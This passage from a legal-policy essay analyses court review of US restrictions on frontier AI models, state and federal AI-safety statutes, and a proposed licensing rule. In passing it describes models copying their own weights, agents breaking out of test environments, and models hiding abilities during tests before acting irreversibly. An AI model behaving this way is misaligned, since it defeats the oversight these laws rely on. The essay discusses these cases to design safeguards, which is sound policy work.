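Under the 2018 supply-chain statute, a company has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The statute in the California case instead bars court review when officials limit disclosure of their decision. Lawfare argued that this bar might protect only the choice to keep information secret, and that Anthropic had several ways around it in any case. A company that receives an export letter cannot file an ordinary petition or suit, but it has three other arguments.

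One possible challenge is that the order violates the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after learning that he was gay. The statute left dismissals to the director's judgment, so ordinary review was unavailable, but the Supreme Court let the constitutional claims proceed because Congress had not clearly barred them. A developer could likewise claim that an export letter punished its speech. It would need evidence of motive, like the public statements in the California case, and a more careful administration would not provide any. In a brief for 149 former judges, Gibson Dunn (2026) argued that there is no national-security exception to judicial review. That is generally correct, but judges can review a case and still defer heavily to the government.

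A company can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their statutory power. In 2025 the Supreme Court called this argument a "Hail Mary pass" because it succeeds only when an agency plainly violates a specific limit. The D.C. Circuit applied the same standard in 2022 when it denied relief to a Chinese textile company that Commerce had placed on a trade blacklist. A developer could argue that using a model remotely is not an export, but Commerce could offer a plausible reply, and that might be enough to defeat the claim.

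The third argument concerns notice, and the leading case is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them, citing national security. By statute, no court could review the president's findings. The D.C. Circuit accepted that, but held that the statute did not clearly bar a claim about fair procedure. The government had to notify Ralls of its action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but did not have to disclose anything classified.

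*Ralls* would have given Anthropic a good argument for a written account of the unclassified evidence against Fable, which outside experts could then have checked. The government could have replied that Ralls already owned its wind farms, while courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, though this argument is weaker for Anthropic's American customers, who also lost the models. The government could also have claimed an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A jailbreak that criminals were about to use might also justify acting before a hearing. Lin rejected a similar claim in the California case because the government had shown no urgency.

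The right to notice can also offer little protection in practice. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the Pentagon's determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The majority still found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Some of the secrecy and speed in the June measures serves a sound purpose. A public hearing on a jailbreak would show attackers how to use it, and developers who knew the questions in a government test could train a model to pass them. Notice and comment on a general rule takes at least seven months, whereas criminals can use a working jailbreak the same day. An order against a model on a company's own servers is also easy to reverse. If officials issue one by mistake, customers lose access for a few weeks, but if they wrongly wait, a hospital or power company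 may suffer an irreversible attack.

Even critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let presidents temporarily restrict a model. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Those reasons justify hiding much less than the government hid. Attackers would learn little from knowing who decides, the deadline, the general type of danger, or how much improvement over existing models officials consider too much. Commerce could also have disclosed more after it lifted the restriction. The need to act quickly supports a brief order, but it doesn't excuse officials from defending that order soon afterward.

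Secrecy also makes it harder to know whether the testers are competent, and it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the new test, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

### The sample rule as an emergency power

If Congress enacted the sample rule with the same exemption from review as export controls, developers would still know from the compute threshold which models the agency could block, which is more warning than Anthropic had. However, no court could make the agency define "unacceptable", compare similar models or answer objections. The agency could keep a model from the public for years on evidence that would fail review under *State Farm*.

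A developer could still sue if the agency punished it for its opinions or withheld unclassified evidence. Its case would be much weaker if officials blocked it because they honestly misread a test. The developer might learn enough to show the officials their mistake, but it could not make a court correct it.

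## Writing the limits into an AI statute

Apart from constitutional limits, judges can hold an agency only to limits that legislators have enacted. Four recent American texts show how legislators have tried to limit rules about catastrophic AI risk. California's governor vetoed one, two are now state law, and the fourth is a bill in Congress.

### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* came closest to controlling releases. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to protect the weights, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor, and test for *critical harms* before release. These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Mass casualties or at least $500 million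 of damage also counted if they resulted from cyberattacks or from crimes that a model committed largely on its own. A catch-all clause added other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill would have barred a developer from using a model or offering it to the public if the developer found an unreasonable risk of such harm, as Inside Global Tech explains. The developer would have made that decision without asking an official, and the state's attorney general could have sued if it decided badly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

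A year later Newsom signed a successor, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which relies on disclosure. It keeps the 10^26 figure but does not stop anyone from releasing a model. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

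New York's first version of the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment repealed that version and replaced it with one much closer to California's, without the bar (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new version cut maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

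The leading federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Six members from both parties sponsor it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It adds yearly audits and, for the largest developers, continuing assessment by private inspectors licensed by the Commerce Department. It also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

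| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties at two levels of revenue and spending |
| Harm that counts | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage for some harms | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
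| Main duties | Safeguards, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | Similar, plus audits, licensed inspectors and emergency orders |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general and new office | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general |
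| Updating | An agency could reset the compute figure from 2027 | Yearly advice to the Legislature | The new office can make rules | Commerce can raise the thresholds but not lower them |
| Expiry | None | None | None | Emergency orders lapse, but the Act does not |

The three later texts define *catastrophic risk* in nearly the same words. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. None of the texts sets a minimum probability. This does little harm in a disclosure law, where a low threshold leads to a longer report, but it matters far more in the FRONTIER Act, where the same definition also controls the power to suspend a model.

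The bill allows an emergency order only against an *imminent catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition requires the risk, but not the harm, to be close in time. If a model creates a foreseeable risk today of a disaster in thirty years, the secretary could call that risk present. Congress could fix this by requiring either that the harm itself be near or that the last chance to prevent it be about to pass.

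The bill's private inspectors would use a different standard. They would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are enough to make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard again relies on the arithmetic of Learned Hand's formula, so an inspector could fail any model by assuming a tiny chance that it causes extinction, or pass it by assuming a tiny chance that it leads to a cure for every cancer.

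Senate negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators' draft gave federal courts a part in enforcement. The talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

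A federal statute could also end much state regulation. The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) welcomes the idea of a single national law and considers a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating.

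No court seems to have ruled yet on either state's frontier-model law. A developer challenging SB 53 would probably rely on the Ninth Circuit's climate-disclosure decision and attack the provisions that call for predictions.

### What each trigger misses

A compute threshold is easy to check, because developers know how many operations they used and chip records can confirm it. Its accuracy declines as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 8 × 10^26 operations would then need 10^26 three years later, and a developer could soon afterward reach it without crossing the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring many harmless models above it. A small model can also be trained on a large one's answers, or make up for its size by using more computation on each question,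 and a count of training operations does not fully capture either.

The FRONTIER Act handles this drift badly because it directs Commerce to consider efficiency gains when setting the threshold but allows only increases. If efficient methods made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold. SB 1047 had a different problem, because its agency could change the compute figure but not the $100 million cost test. If 10^26 operations had cost exactly $100 million when the law took effect and the price had then halved, a developer could have used nearly twice as many operations before the law applied.

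Thresholds based on company size are just as easy to check, and they spare small firms the cost of compliance. But revenue doesn't measure what a company has built. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit only if it has had both more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would avoid both duties. California's legislators recognised this gap and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

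Capability thresholds track the danger itself, so they would cover a small company with a dangerous model. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it, and people can dispute the quality of the tests. A developer could also avoid the rule by never testing its model. A sensible statute would use compute to decide who must test, let regulators require tests from smaller developers where there is specific evidence of danger, and allow only the test results to justify a restriction.

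### If-then rules

An *if-then rule* imposes duties on a developer only after someone shows that its model has an ability the rule specifies in advance. For example, if untrained people using a model complete a specified laboratory procedure in more than 30% of attempts, the developer must keep the weights private and check the identity of users who ask about that field.

These rules let people agree on a law while disagreeing about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks AI will never help anyone build a weapon should expect the duties never to begin, while someone who expects it next year gets a response that legislators have already approved, without months of argument after the test result arrives.

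The rule has to allow for abilities that grow between tests. Suppose results on the laboratory procedure have risen by as much as 8 percentage points from one test to the next. If officials consider 30% dangerous, a trigger at 22% would normally start the duties in time. However, it would also restrict models scoring between 22% and 30% before they reach the dangerous level, and a sudden jump of 15 points could still take a model from below the trigger to above 30% between tests.

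If-then rules are harder to write for loss of control, but early signs can serve as triggers. A statute could say that if a model copies its own weights to an outside computer during a test, the developer must cut the model's network access until an independent team has examined it. Applying this rule would not require anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction.

The enacted laws leave the most important choices to developers. When SB 53 was in committee, legislators amended it to require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety plans and disclose when a model exceeded them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and may later relax them if it publishes a reason within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act is similar but lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety plans, so officials could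 eventually prescribe some of the thresholds. Published government thresholds would be more reliable than private ones, provided officials revised them as often as the tests changed.

### The sample rule, redrafted

The sample rule lets an agency bar the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the developer shows that the model poses no unacceptable catastrophic risk. Eight clauses could replace this rule. The numbers are illustrative, and legislators could reasonably choose others.

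> 1. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must file its test results and incident records before release. The agency may restrict release only to prevent a single event that kills more than 1,000 people or causes more than $10 billion of damage through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or a model acting beyond human control. The agency may raise or lower the 10^26 figure by rule.

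This clause provides what the nondelegation and fair-notice cases require, and it meets Dorf's demand for examples of what the government cannot do. The agency could not use it against a model that spreads political falsehoods or puts people out of work. The casualty threshold is higher than in the enacted statutes because banning a product is harsher than requiring a report, and one bad train crash could cause 50 serious injuries. Letting the agency lower the compute threshold is a lesser concern because crossing it triggers only paperwork.

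The clause would leave some harms uncovered. If a model helped criminals empty a million bank accounts one at a time, each theft might be too small to count. Congress would also have to amend the statute to cover any danger it hadn't listed. SB 1047's catch-all clause avoided that delay, but a judge would have had trouble determining its limits.

> 2. Before restricting a model's release, the agency must find in writing that the model creates a significant risk of a named harm. The finding must be based on tests of the model, or on incidents involving it or a closely similar model. The agency must explain each inference from that evidence to the harm and respond to the main contrary evidence. When judging the size of the risk, it must take into account any doubt about the theory of harm.

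The benzene decision requires a finding of this kind, and *Turner*, *Pfizer* and *State Farm* each require part of it. The last sentence lets the agency discount a risk for doubt about the theory instead of first proving the theory more likely true than false. The benzene opinion left open whether an agency may do this. The agency still needs evidence about this model, so it cannot rely on pure conjecture.

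The FRONTIER Act also requires a written finding, but the secretary must include a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one. An administration could therefore avoid the assessment by publishing no methods. Clause 2 prevents this, but it delays action because the agency cannot act until it has tested something. It also does not cover any hazard that produces no measurable sign before it occurs.

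> 3. The agency must impose the least restrictive measure it finds adequate. It must consider better safeguards, screening users and withholding the weights before it bars all outside access.

Strict scrutiny and European proportionality both call for the narrowest measure that would work. The House bill lets the secretary limit an order to certain users or channels of access, but does not require the secretary to prefer a narrow order to a broad one. The agency will need longer to compare four measures than to impose one, and it may choose one that is too weak. It should therefore judge each safeguard against a persistent attacker. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 300 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

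> 4. The developer must run the agency's published tests and produce every relevant record it holds. The agency must then prove that its finding is more likely right than wrong.

This clause splits the burden of proof. The developer has the *burden of production*, the duty to present evidence, because it holds the model and the records. The agency has the *burden of persuasion*, as *Freedman* requires of a censor and *Brown* requires under strict scrutiny.

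An early draft of SB 1047 required far more of developers. To avoid most of the bill's duties, a developer had to make what the California Senate Judiciary Committee calls a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Few developers could honestly make that determination for a general-purpose model.

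Clause 4 gives up real protection because it favours release when a complete and honest record still leaves the danger unclear. Legislators who think the First Amendment doesn't protect model weights might put both burdens on the developer instead, but courts that disagreed could strike down the whole statute.

> 5. The agency has five days to identify missing records and must decide within 30 days of receiving them. It may take 30 more days if it gives a court good reasons. If it does not decide in time, the developer may release the model. In an emergency, the agency may act before completing these steps if it states its evidence in writing, but the action may last no more than 14 days.

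The deadline is meant to satisfy *Freedman* and the Dallas licensing case, in which inspections had no time limit. The five-day rule stops the agency from delaying the start of the review period by calling every file incomplete. A dangerous model will sometimes go on sale because testing is unfinished, but the agency can reduce that risk by asking for early versions during training.

The emergency power is for cases like a jailbreak that criminals are already using. Its fourteen-day limit makes officials collect proof quickly. A biological evaluation with human participants may take longer than that, so the agency would have to show a court at least preliminary results to keep the model off the market past the limit.

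> 6. The developer may immediately challenge any restriction in court. The judge receives the full record. Lawyers and experts with security clearance see the secret parts on the developer's behalf, and the developer receives a summary that omits the dangerous details. The court must rule within 21 days, or within seven days for an emergency restriction.

*Freedman* requires prompt review, and *Ralls* requires the government to share its unclassified evidence. Criminal courts have used unclassified summaries in place of secret documents since 1980, when Congress let judges approve them. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. A judge who has seven days to learn how a jailbreak works may also get it wrong, so a standing panel of independent technical advisers would help.

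Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would wait longer for court review. A provisional order can last 45 days. The developer may ask for a hearing inside the department within ten days, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. Ordinary court review begins only with a final order, so officials could impose another 18-day restriction like the one on Anthropic's models without defending it in an ordinary lawsuit. The bill still allows lawsuits claiming that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could claim that a particular order punished it for its opinions, and Congress should expressly allow that claim.

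> 7. The agency must apply the same tests and limits to models with similar abilities, or explain the difference in writing. It may not consider a developer's opinions or public statements.

This clause puts *State Farm*'s requirement of consistent reasons and the First Amendment rule against retaliation into the statute. It would have required the government to explain why it sent Anthropic a compulsory letter and OpenAI a request. The agency would act somewhat more slowly because it would have to look at rival models first. It would also sometimes cover fewer models, because a restriction is harder to justify when a comparable foreign model is already public.

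> 8. Each restriction ends after 90 days unless the agency makes a new finding on current evidence. The power to impose restrictions ends after five years unless Congress renews it.

Clause 8 sets a fixed expiry date, which European precautionary measures usually lack. Final orders under the House bill also expire, after 90 days, but the secretary can renew them without limit. A one-year restriction would need four renewals. The Act itself never expires, although its sponsors' broader June draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the draft's other provisions, which ranged from workforce training to international standards.

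Expiry clauses are weaker in practice than they look. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on sixteen new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date still forces a debate and makes supporters find the votes to renew the power. But a deadlocked Congress might let a useful power lapse by accident, so renewal should come up well before the final date.

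### Whether evidence would come too late

Under clause 2, the agency has to wait for test results or incidents. Critics can fairly reply that this would be too late for some disasters. If a model escaped control permanently, the escape might be the first convincing evidence of the danger, and a law that required proof would have failed to prevent it.

Suppose that 1 in 200 new frontier models could cause a catastrophe after release, developers release 20 a year, and tests detect 80% of the dangerous ones. The agency would then miss one dangerous model every 50 years on average. If better tests detected 95%, it would miss one every 200 years. Nobody knows what share of models are dangerous, and a statute can't change that share directly, but it can improve detection. A duty to produce evidence is therefore more valuable than a power to act without it.

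A duty to test or report can begin while a hazard is still conjectural, because it restricts a developer much less than a ban does. OSHA used the same reasoning when it ordered medical monitoring in cottonseed mills. The duty should cover models that developers use only internally, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both call for regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

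The definition of an incident determines what developers must report. California's legislators narrowed some categories of incident in SB 53 to those that result in harm, according to another California State Assembly analysis. If an agent breaks out of a test environment but injures nobody, the escape might therefore go unreported. The federal FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control and gives developers 72 hours to report it. The federal definition is better because near misses are the main way to learn of a danger before people die.

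Other parts of the redraft also allow earlier action. If-then triggers can start precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level, and the 14-day emergency power lets officials act on incomplete evidence. A separate statute could require secure containment of all frontier models during testing, which would be a small burden compared with a ban.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. The redrafted rule would not stop a model that hid an ability in every test, caused no incident, and then did something irreversible. Only a rule that barred models without requiring evidence against them would do so, and it would also bar harmless models, with no stage at which their developers could prove their case. Anyone who thinks the hidden danger is likely should argue openly for a general pause, enacted by Congress for a fixed term. That would be more honest than giving an agency unlimited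 power and hoping it used that power only on the right models.

### Whether officials would stretch the power, or companies capture it

Past uses of regulatory power give people reason to distrust licensing. Officials used a 1944 disease statute to halt evictions and export controls to withdraw an AI model from American customers. Regulators can also easily claim to oversee more things. A Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power.

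*Capture* is the opposite danger, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can use safety rules against smaller rivals because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $5 million outside evaluation takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion, and 10% at one that earns $50 million. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. The endorsement does not prove capture, since the bill's heaviest duties fall on OpenAI and companies of similar size.

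The bill's private inspectors are a more serious concern. Each large developer hires its own inspector from the licensed list, so an inspector who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The credit-rating agencies that overrated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were in the same position. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government report on the inspectors' independence. But it protects inspectors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Having Commerce assign inspectors and pay them from a fee on all large developers would be safer, even if each assessment took longer to arrange.

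Several clauses of the redraft make the power harder to use beyond its purpose. Naming the harms keeps officials from using it on unrelated problems, and requiring equal application makes it risky to favour one company. Published tests let a small developer know what it must do, and a court can check the reasons for any refusal. These clauses don't help if Congress later amends the statute, or if judges accept whatever the agency calls significant.

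Officials can restrict a model even without a licensing law, as the export-control order of June 2026 showed. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent a repeat by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed the procedure. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason for an order, such as keeping technology from foreigners. Congress could make that harder by requiring the procedure for any order that in practice withdraws a model from the American public, whatever reason officials give.
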